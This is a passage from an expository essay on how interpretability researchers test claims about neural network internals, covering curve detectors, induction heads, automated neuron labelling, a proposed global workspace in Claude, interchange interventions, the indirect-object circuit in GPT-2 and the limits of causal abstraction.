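One line of evidence came from feature visualisation, in which a program starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a neuron fire more strongly. For these neurons it always produced curves, even when the researchers also optimised for variety. Clock faces, or a curve on one run and fur on the next, would have counted against the label. But an image that makes a neuron fire extremely strongly may not resemble the images that usually activate it.

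The researchers therefore also looked at ordinary photographs, focusing on neuron 379, which fires at about 11% of image positions. They sampled images from its whole range of activation and found clear curves at the top, imperfect curves lower down and mostly straight lines near zero. The most strongly negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve. His groups corresponded well to different levels of activation. Many of the images that activated the neuron most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. But in that case he would have found many curves with low activations.

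At weak activations, the neuron fired for many images in which Cammarata had found no curve. To investigate, the researchers multiplied the previous layer's activations by the weights leading to the neuron and turned the result into a picture. Faint curves appeared, and they concluded that he had missed them. They may well be right, since he had begun to see afterimages after hundreds of images. But they resolved a disagreement between two tests in favour of calling the neuron a curve detector, and they did so by interpreting pictures in which they expected to see curves. They also declined to report what share of all curves the neuron catches. Strong activations are so rare that most images classed as curves produced weak or no activation, partly because of labelling errors. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output.

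Two further tests relied less on human judgement. In the first, the researchers rotated photographs that excited one of the neurons. Its activation fell smoothly as that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. There would be no reason to expect this pattern from detectors for clocks or wheels. In the second, they drew artificial curves of varying radius, orientation and colour. The best drawings raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average over photographs, and colour made little difference. Angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded them off. A neuron that responded to any line at the right slant would not have responded more strongly to the rounded versions.

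The weights provided a different kind of evidence. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued that the connections show how earlier line and curve detectors combine to make the curve neurons, and how later neurons use these to build circles and spirals. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then set the weights of a small network by hand, without training it, to implement the algorithm they believed InceptionV1 had learned. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as the real ones did, across a range of radii and orientations.

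The network built from the researchers' description would probably have failed if they had misunderstood how the weights combine or left out an essential step. Its success shows that the algorithm they described is enough to produce curve detection. But the published comparison used drawn curves, which the description was meant to explain, so it doesn't show that the description captures everything the real neurons do.

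The real neurons also behave in ways that no one would expect from the label. They respond more strongly when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve. The researchers called this "combing" and found it in other vision networks, including one trained on photographs of places. They could not decide whether the cause was wheel spokes, clock markings, fur or a side effect of how the circuit forms. Tiny changes in a drawn curve could also shift the activation by several standard deviations.

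Even so, this is strong evidence that the neurons detect curves, because the tests could have failed in different ways and the rotation results, the drawings and the weights are largely independent of one another. But the researchers had chosen an unusually clean case, so its success is weak evidence of how many other neurons would pass.

### The missing orientations

A plot of the ten neurons' responses showed two large gaps, which weakened the claim that they cover every orientation. The researchers suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to two quite different orientations, partly filled these gaps. If a double-curve neuron is a case of superposition, a method for separating superposed features might find single-curve detectors where the gaps are.

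In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the early layers of the same network. Some dictionary entries closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations in the gaps between those neurons, which she confirmed with the artificial curves designed for the original study. One double-curve neuron contributed mainly to three entries: two single-curve detectors and another double-curve detector. Gorton suspected that the remaining double-curve entry was a failure of the SAE. She trained two more SAEs with heavier penalties on the entries' strengths, and as the penalty rose, the double-curve entry weakened and the single-curve entries grew.

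The curve study had shown where the gaps were, but it had not predicted that directions combining several neurons would fill them. Mendeleev, by contrast, left a gap below aluminium in his periodic table and published an atomic weight and a density for the missing element, gallium, before anyone had isolated it. Gorton searched for curve detectors after training, in a dictionary with eight times as many entries as there were neurons. She called her paper a very early report of examples and did not try to show that they were typical.

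The new entries could also have a more mundane explanation. A curve whose orientation lies between those of two neurons excites both of them moderately. If an SAE has spare entries, it can reduce its penalty by giving this mixture its own entry. Gap-filling entries could then appear wherever a property varies continuously, even if the intermediate orientation has no separate role in later layers. In 2025 Eric Michaud, Gorton and Tom McGrath analysed a related problem, in which an SAE can, in some conditions, use a large share of its entries to subdivide a few continuous features.

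The result is therefore stronger evidence than a fit made entirely afterwards, because the gaps and the test images existed beforehand, but it is weaker than a prediction like Mendeleev's. A more demanding test would be to predict from a new entry's orientation which neurons in the next layer should have strong weights along it, and then check those weights.

### Induction heads

The best-known example of a nomological network in language models concerns *induction heads*, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Mrs" and raises the probability of "Dursley". In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues linked these heads to several other measurable things.

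The claimed mechanism needs two heads in different layers. One marks each token with information about the token before it, and the other, the induction head, searches for the marker that matches the current token. An ordinary attention-only network with one layer should therefore have no induction heads, and Olsson and colleagues found none. In larger networks, the heads appeared during a short period early in training, when the networks also became much better at *in-context learning*, which here means predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones.

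A third factor might have caused this coincidence in time, so the researchers changed the architecture to let a single layer do the matching. One-layer networks then showed the same sudden improvement, and deeper ones showed it earlier. Removing the heads from small networks also greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence for large networks was mainly correlational.

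Later work supported part of this network of claims and weakened another. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. They ablated each kind in twelve language models and found that performance on tasks learned from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads began as induction heads earlier in training. The result casts doubt on the broad claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, but researchers can give up that claim and keep the separate claim that induction heads copy repeated patterns.

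### Scoring a label

The researchers who studied curve detectors expected their work on ten neurons to take a week, but it took months. Nobody can study the millions of features in a large SAE that closely, so researchers have automated only one of the tests, which checks whether a feature's label predicts its activations on new text.

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, and to test the labels. GPT-4 first read passages that strongly activated a neuron, together with the activation for each token, and wrote a label. Then, given only the label and new passages, GPT-4 predicted the activation for each token on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of the new passages strongly activated the neuron, and the rest were random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

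For example, suppose the label is "French words", the sentence is "She said bonjour to the chef", and each word is one token. GPT-4 might predict activations of 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 4, because "chef" came into English from French. If the actual activations are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, the correlation is 0.92. But a neuron that responds only to greetings would give the same activations on this sentence, and so the same score. The score can distinguish "French words" from "greetings" only if the new passages contain French that isn't a greeting, or greetings in other languages.

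Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and most scored poorly. Even a well-written label can score poorly if the neuron responds to several unrelated things, because no short label will predict such a neuron well.

A label can also score well on new text from the source that suggested it and still be wrong elsewhere. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used four collections of text to find the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons and directions in BERT, an earlier language model. The sentences from one collection often suggested a clear concept, but those from another suggested a different concept for the same neuron. Gorton cites this finding as her reason for sampling images from ten levels of activation instead of only the strongest.

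In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested some of the best-scoring GPT-2 XL labels more strictly. They read each label as a claim that the neuron fires on all texts that fit the description and on no others, and created sentences to test both parts of that claim. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether the named concept affected the output through them. Even the highest-scoring labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the labels implied. A label can have a high correlation if it gets the few strongest activations right, so a high correlation is a much weaker result than an exact match between the label and the texts on which the neuron fires.

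In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues replaced token-by-token prediction with simpler questions, such as which of several passages activate the feature. These took less compute, which made it practical to score labels for millions of SAE entries. In 2025 Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that labels based on inputs often describe a feature's effect on the output poorly. Adding information about the words the feature promotes improved the labels. This information comes from a second link in the network, between the feature and the output, but more than one meaning can still fit a feature's effect on words, as with the coffee direction.

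Some newer methods describe a whole activation in free text instead of labelling one entry at a time. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mention three. One patches the activation into a prompt that leads the model itself to describe it. Another trains a model to answer questions about an activation. The third trains a "natural-language autoencoder" to describe the activation in words and then reconstruct it from that description. They regard such methods as more expressive than their own, but more resource-intensive and more likely to produce descriptions with no basis in the activation. The autoencoder's descriptions can at least be tested by how well they allow the activation to be reconstructed. Good reconstruction shows that the words carry information about the activation, though not necessarily the information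 a human reader would take from them.

### A workspace in a language model

The main claim of Gurnee and colleagues is much broader than a label, and they tested it with predictions from a theory of the human brain. According to *global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel without our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all these processes can use it, and this is the information that we can report and reason with. The Anthropic team asked whether Claude models have something that functions like this workspace, and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

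They began with the property of being reportable. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in an activation would change the network's final state at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t. Combining J_ℓ with the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A large value along the "spider" direction means the activation tends, across many contexts, to make the model write "spider" now or later. The researchers call this method the *Jacobian lens*. They use the name *J-space* for the activations formed by adding up a few of these directions, typically no more than 25.

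The calculation does not require these directions to take part in reasoning or to be useful for many tasks. Under workspace theory, the contents of a workspace must do both, so the researchers had further predictions to test. Many of the tests use a swap, which exchanges the strengths along two lens directions and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

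| Property of a workspace | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its contents are reportable | Ask for any sport, then swap another sport into the J-space part of the activation, or into the rest | The new item reaches the top five outputs in 59% of trials for the J-space part, and in 5% for the rest |
| Instructions can control its contents | Ask the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copies an unrelated sentence | "Orange" leads the lens readout in many layers; without such instructions, target concepts almost never appear |
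| It takes part in reasoning | Swap an unspoken step, such as "spider" for "ant" in a question about the number of legs | The answer changes to match in 70% of trials |
| Many processes can use the same content | Make one swap, such as France for China, before questions about capitals, languages and continents | The answer changes to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
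| Automatic tasks do not need it | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model handles a Spanish passage | The model names the language as French, but continues the passage in Spanish |
| It holds little at once | Count the lens directions that are active above chance | About 25, which account for less than 10% of the variation in activations |
| Its contents are broadcast | Measure how strongly the next MLP amplifies lens directions | Up to about ten times as strongly as random directions |

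One of the most telling results involves an automatic task, continuing a passage. Across eight passages, the model's answers to questions about them followed the swap almost every time, while its continuations hardly changed. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens readout about equally often in both tasks, so if the swap had simply damaged everything to do with Spanish, the continuations should have gotten worse too.

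The test of whether many processes can use the same content was less successful, since the ordinary swap failed in 116 of 192 trials. Failures were more common where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, particularly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or that its directions for them may not match the lens directions for number tokens. The first explanation would limit the role of the workspace, while the second would mean that an assumption about the lens was wrong. Their results do not distinguish between the two.

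### What the workspace critics said

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three separate assessments by outside experts whom Anthropic invited to respond. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of workspace theory, objected in their first draft that the study had not shown *ignition*, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of content into the workspace. They proposed presenting a stimulus at graded strengths and checking whether the J-space switched on at a threshold while earlier layers responded gradually.

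The Anthropic team then ran a version of this test. They blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and put the result in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The measurement did not use the Jacobian lens, but this shift from gradual to abrupt switching occurred at the depth where the team had already placed the start of the workspace using statistics from the lens.

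This was a real prediction, because critics proposed the experiment before anyone knew the result. How much the result supports the workspace claim depends on how often sharp switching occurs in networks without a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Janiak and colleagues that gradually varying the inputs to language models produces sharp boundaries in their middle layers. If most transformers behave this way for a reason unrelated to workspaces, the switching is weak evidence for one. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the new results point to a system of limited capacity, but think it is unclear whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace.

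Patrick Butlin and colleagues, most of them at Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems might be conscious, distinguish three claims of increasing strength. The first is that some representations are available for report and reasoning, and Butlin and colleagues think the evidence for it is strong. The second is that shared mechanisms bind these representations into a single stream, which Butlin and colleagues are not convinced of. The third is that the stream works as the theory describes, with limited entry and broadcast to a set of specialised modules. They note that the study does not show the modules this claim requires.

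Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports replicating the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He thinks there is overwhelming evidence that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory, but he had already expected this for reasons unrelated to the brain. A network that works something out in several steps has to store the intermediate results, and if many later circuits need the same result, storing it in a consistent format is efficient. Nanda adds that workspace theory did seem to make useful predictions, but that it is easy to read too much into results interpreted afterwards.

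His account is a serious rival because it predicts several of the same results. A simple working memory would also let a swap of "spider" for "ant" change the number of legs the model gives, and let one representation of France serve several questions. To favour workspace theory over this simpler account, researchers need evidence for predictions on which the two differ, such as competition for limited space and sudden entry, and that evidence is thinner. For instance, the estimate of about 25 active directions counts directions for tokens, many of which may belong to one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any time across all layers, and only one or two within a single layer.

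### When the tests share a bias

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the tests are independent. Suppose again that a false claim passes each of three tests 30% of the time, but that every pass comes from the same fault in the measuring instrument. The false claim then passes all three 30% of the time, instead of 2.7%. A true claim still passes all three about 73% of the time, so the combined likelihood ratio falls from 27 to about 2.4. Passing every test raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.2 to only 0.38.

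In 1981, the philosopher William Wimsatt, who defended agreement between independent methods as a guide to what is real, described a misleading case of agreement in biology. Many mathematical models had agreed that natural selection between groups of animals is too weak to matter much. The biologist Michael Wade found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that made this conclusion likely from the start, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than the number of models had made it seem.

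Label scoring can have the same problem, because the same language model often writes the label and predicts activations from it. If GPT-4 interprets a vague label such as "formal language" as the pattern it has just seen, the score will be high even if a human would read the label differently. Using a different model as the predictor would help only if that model didn't interpret vague labels in the same way.

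Most of the evidence about the J-space comes from one tool, the Jacobian lens, and Butlin and colleagues identify a bias that could affect several of the results at once. The lens selects directions by their influence on later outputs, so it is not very surprising that MLPs amplify them or that swapping them changes answers. Gurnee and colleagues raise a similar concern about where the workspace begins. They locate its start partly by where lens readouts become meaningful, but the lens may be failing to read earlier layers.

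The researchers took some precautions against this. In one experiment, they identified unspoken steps without the lens by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same step. Only then did they divide the resulting direction into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which carried most of the variation, changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the J-space from changing in response. They also measured amplification for directions from a sparse autoencoder, which they had not chosen for influence on outputs. Amplification was strongest for the directions most closely aligned with the J-space. Both experiments add a second method but still use the lens to decide what belongs to the J-space.

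Comparison cases can expose a bias that additional tests would share, and networks with random weights are one option. Gurnee and colleagues used a different comparison when they searched for attention heads that copy J-space content between positions. They repeated the search with a rotated copy of the lens directions, which kept the angles between the directions but pointed them elsewhere in the activation space, and found no comparably distinct group of heads. The angles alone therefore do not explain the copying. But rotation also removes the directions' influence on the output, so this comparison cannot answer the objection from Butlin and colleagues. To answer it, researchers would need directions that affect the output just as strongly but were chosen without reference to words.

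## Confirmation by intervention

Many of the workspace tests were interventions. Some philosophers and interpretability researchers think that changing a part and seeing the effect a claim implies is stronger evidence for the claim than any number of agreeing measurements.

### Hacking's electrons

Ian Hacking gave the best-known version of this argument in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). His example was an experiment that searched for fractions of an electron's charge on a small ball of niobium. To adjust the ball's charge, the experimenters sprayed it with positrons or electrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

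Hacking argued that physicists use electrons as tools for studying other things. His main example was an electron gun at Stanford, which shone laser light on a gallium arsenide crystal to produce electrons that mostly spun the same way. In 1978, physicists fired this beam at a target and found that electrons with one spin scattered slightly more often than electrons with the other, by about one part in 10,000. They learned something new about the weak nuclear force from this difference. The gun's designers relied on only a few causal properties of electrons and could disagree about the rest of the theory. Hacking therefore thought we could believe in electrons without believing any complete theory of them.

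David Resnik replied in 1994 that the argument does need theory, because the gun's success is evidence for electrons only if one already accepts that the gun works by means of electrons. Joseph Priestley's experiments in the 1780s show why this matters. He heated red lead in hydrogen, which he called "inflammable air". The hydrogen removed oxygen from the red lead, so the gas disappeared and the red lead turned into metal. Priestley could produce this result whenever he liked, but he believed that he was adding phlogiston to the lead.

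Axel Gelfert argued in 2003 that being able to manipulate something does not show that it is a separate object. Engineers routinely manipulate semiconductor "holes", which behave like positively charged particles, but a hole is only a place where an electron is missing.

Holes pose little problem for interpretability, since nobody claims that a feature is an object separate from the network's activations. Priestley's case is more worrying. Hacking could answer that Priestley manipulated something real and merely described it wrongly, but in interpretability the description is usually what is in dispute. An intervention can confirm a description only if it tests a prediction so specific that it would probably fail if the description were wrong.

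### Interchange interventions

Suppose a network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. A researcher claims that it first adds a and b, stores the result at a particular site in a middle layer, and adds c later. The claimed algorithm has one intermediate variable, s:

s = a + b

output = s + c

On the input (1, 2, 3) the network outputs 6. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), records the activation at the site, and patches that activation into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the site holds s, it now holds 9, while c is still 3, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. This is an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching in which the researcher uses an algorithm to predict the output. The input that supplies the activation is the *source*, and the input that receives it is the *base*.

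An output of 12 rules out a site with no effect, which would leave the output at 6, and a site that already holds the full sum, which would give 15. But it does not rule out a site that holds a + c or b + c, because each number in this source is 3 larger than in the base. A second source, (4, 7, 10), gives a different output for each candidate.

| What the site holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 10) |
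|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | 12 | 16 |
| b + c | 12 | 18 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 21 |
| a only | 9 | 9 |
| b only | 9 | 11 |
| c only | 9 | 13 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many input pairs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the patched network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

An idle site can score above zero. If a and b are random whole numbers from 0 to 9, two inputs have the same a + b about 7% of the time. In those cases the algorithm predicts no change, so an idle site passes. If the intermediate variable has only two equally common values, an idle site in a network that does the task perfectly scores 50%.

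*Causal abstraction* is the general theory behind this test. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write its central condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The map ω turns i into the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. One can patch the network, run it and translate the result, or set s to 9 in the algorithm and run that. If the algorithm abstracts the network, both methods give the same answer for every intervention in the chosen set. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how close a network comes to this. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) shows that the same framework can describe ablation, steering, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders.

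### Variables spread over several neurons

A variable need not have a neuron of its own. Suppose that the middle layer of the adding network has two neurons:

n₁ = 0.8s + 0.6c

n₂ = −0.6s + 0.8c

The output is 1.4n₁ + 0.2n₂, which equals s + c. On the base input (1, 2, 3), n₁ is 4.2 and n₂ is 0.6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), n₁ is 10.8 and n₂ is −0.6. Patching n₁ alone gives an output of 15.24, and patching n₂ alone gives 5.76. Neither output matches the prediction of 12, so a researcher who tested only single neurons would wrongly conclude that the network does not use a + b.

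Rotating the coordinates recovers the variables, since 0.8n₁ − 0.6n₂ = s and 0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂ = c. The researcher replaces only s, which gives s = 9 and c = 3. Rotating back gives n₁ = 9 and n₂ = −3, so the output is 12.6 − 0.6 = 12.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. *Distributed alignment search*, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a rotation to make the patched network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible, then measures accuracy on new pairs. The researchers tried it on a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Two matching pairs count as "same", and so do two mismatched pairs. The obvious algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. As Geiger, Harding and Icard recount, the researchers could not match this algorithm to sets of neurons,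 but they could match it to the network after a rotation.

### Causal scrubbing and the axioms

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed *causal scrubbing* in 2022. It tests a claim by making changes that should have no effect if the claim is true. If a site in the adding network holds only a + b, its activation on (1, 2, 3) should be interchangeable with its activation on (3, 0, 8), since a + b is 3 in both cases. The researcher makes such replacements at random throughout the network and measures how much of the network's performance remains. She also replaces everything that is irrelevant under the claim with activations from unrelated inputs. Without this step, an idle site would pass the test, because replacing its activation has no effect.

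Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both test an explanation mainly by the network's output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also want to check the intermediate steps directly. They require a way to read the explanation's variables from the activations and a way to write values back, and they set four axioms, each of which must hold for all but a small share ε of inputs. Under the first axiom, the value read from the site in the adding network should equal the a + b that the explanation computes from the input. The second applies the same test to each step separately, starting from what the network actually computed before that step. Under the third and fourth, writing in values from the explanation should leave the network's output unchanged, either for everything up to a given point or for a single step. Errors can accumulate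 across steps, so checking single steps is not enough. If each of ten steps fails on a different 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could fail on half of them. Palumbo and colleagues regard the axioms as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

### The indirect-object circuit

The adding network is imaginary. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used interventions to find the circuit with the "name mover" heads in a real language model, GPT-2 small. The researchers called the circuit's task *indirect object identification*, because the right ending for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is the indirect object, "Mary". They generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

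A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the score for "John" from the score for "Mary". This *logit difference* averaged 3.56 over more than 100,000 sentences, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

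The researchers proposed that the model finds all the names, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. To find the parts responsible, they developed *path patching*, which replaces one attention head's output with that head's output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. The change reaches only a chosen target and can't travel through other attention heads. They first used the final scores as the target and found the heads that affect them directly. They then used those heads as the target to find the heads that feed them, and so on back towards the input. Like Hacking's physicists, they used each part they had identified to find the next.

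They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Give the same signal by a different route, using the previous-token heads |
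| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

The name movers put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its score (correlation above 0.81). The researchers also used the weights to calculate what each name mover would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

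The most convincing test concerned the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues thought that these heads carry two signals about the repeated name, its position in the sentence and its identity. They patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences, so that each signal was either correct or pointed to the wrong name, and the identity signal could also be random. The results roughly fitted a simple formula:

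logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1, 0 or −1 if the identity signal is correct, random or reversed. The formula gives −3.30 when both signals are reversed, and the measured value was −3.16. It was 3.55 before patching, so the model's output now favored "John" nearly as strongly as it had favored "Mary". Merely damaging the heads would be unlikely to reverse the output so completely.

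These experiments support the roles of particular groups. To judge the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues set three criteria.

To measure *faithfulness*, the researchers replaced every attention head outside the circuit with its average output on sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

*Completeness* means that the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for a task and needs only one of them. Either circuit alone would be perfectly faithful but incomplete. To detect this, researchers remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compare how well each performs. If the model still works and the circuit doesn't, the circuit is missing something. The indirect-object circuit did well when the researchers removed heads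 at random or one group at a time, but it failed when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads. For the worst set, the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

*Minimality* means that every part is needed. For each part, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal made that part matter. With those heads removed, every part changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, a fairly low bar.

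Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but it failed the completeness test even when the heads to remove were chosen at random. Someone comparing the two circuits on faithfulness alone would therefore have chosen the less complete one.

The researchers also used the explanation to predict errors on new sentences. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

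The description is also far from complete. The researchers did not intervene on the MLPs in the main experiments, although the model cannot do the task without the later ones, and they could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. In 2024 Joseph Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores for this and other circuits depend heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the network, so the 87% figure is specific to one ablation procedure. The task is still a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, uses it on the same model, partly so that its results can be compared with the known circuit.

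The failed completeness test seriously weakens the claim that these 26 heads are the whole mechanism. It weakens the claims about individual groups much less, because reversing the two signals in the S-inhibition heads reliably makes the model choose the wrong name, whatever else the model contains.

### A planned rhyme

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applies interventions to a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written most of the second line without regard to the rhyme and chosen a suitable rhyme only at the end, or it might have chosen "rabbit" before starting the line and written towards it.

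The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with a substitute network built from more interpretable features, and traced how those features influenced one another. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggested that the model was planning its rhyme, but a feature can be active without affecting what the model writes.

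They therefore intervened at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they also injected a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. In tests on 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word about 70% of the time.

Suppressing a feature at the line break changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that they suited the new ending. This should not have happened if the model chose its rhyme only at the end of the line. The suppression result is stronger evidence of planning than the injection result, because suppression removed something the model had computed itself. Injecting "green" shows that the model can write towards a word represented at the line break, which would be true even if the model seldom represented one there without intervention.

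The Anthropic researchers presented their cases as examples of mechanisms that exist in particular contexts and did not claim that the model always works this way. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from these successes. They also noted that the method does not explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that the substitute network may reach the same outputs as the original by different steps. Interventions on the original model partly address this last problem, since they do not depend on the substitute computing in the same way.

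### From causal role to representation

Changing the "rabbit" feature changes the poem, but one could still doubt that the feature *represents* the word "rabbit". Harding's three criteria for representation (information, use and possible misrepresentation) provide a way to settle such doubts.

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a part can meet all three criteria by playing the role of a variable in an algorithm that abstracts the network. In the adding network, the activation at the site varies with a + b, so it carries information. The output depends on the site in the way the algorithm requires, so the network uses the information. After the patch, the site holds 9 during a run in which a + b is 3, and the network outputs 12, as it would if a + b were 9, so we can say the site misrepresents the sum. The S-inhibition heads are a real example. After the patch, they signalled that "Mary"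 was the repeated name, and the model made the mistake one would expect from this false signal.

The argument assumes we already know what the inputs and outputs mean. If the inputs stand for numbers and the output for their sum, we can use the algorithm to infer what the site between them stands for. Geiger, Harding and Icard set aside the question of where the inputs and outputs get their meaning.

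Misrepresentation without a patch is harder to account for. Suppose the network treats 7 + 8 as 14 and is otherwise perfect. The site misrepresents this sum if we take the network to be implementing addition, but not if we take it to be implementing "add a and b, except that 7 + 8 is 14", which matches the network exactly. To call it an error, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits the network slightly worse. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this preference may be justified if simple algorithms predict more successfully in general, or if the system tends to correct such errors. Both justifications rely on something beyond the interchange interventions.

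### Any algorithm in any network

The rotation in the adding network let researchers find a variable spread over two neurons. But if they may use any map, however complicated, they can find almost anything. In 1988 Hilary Putnam raised a similar objection to the idea that the brain implements a computation. He argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, if we may pair the object's states with the automaton's states however we like.

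Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a version of this for causal abstraction. They showed that for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, there is always a map under which the network passes every interchange intervention. The theorem holds under conditions that they consider reasonable, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that for any given output each layer has an activation that can produce it, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers.

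Roughly, this is possible because an activation that is unique to one input identifies that input. A sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activation, calculate the variable the algorithm requires, and after the swap select an activation that produces the required output. With such a map, the adding network would pass as a network that first computes a − b and then adds 2b + c, although the map would be doing that computation.

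Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be learned in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training, on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm had one two-valued variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". A non-linear map reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. It also worked for the two smallest models, which had not learned the task even after full training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

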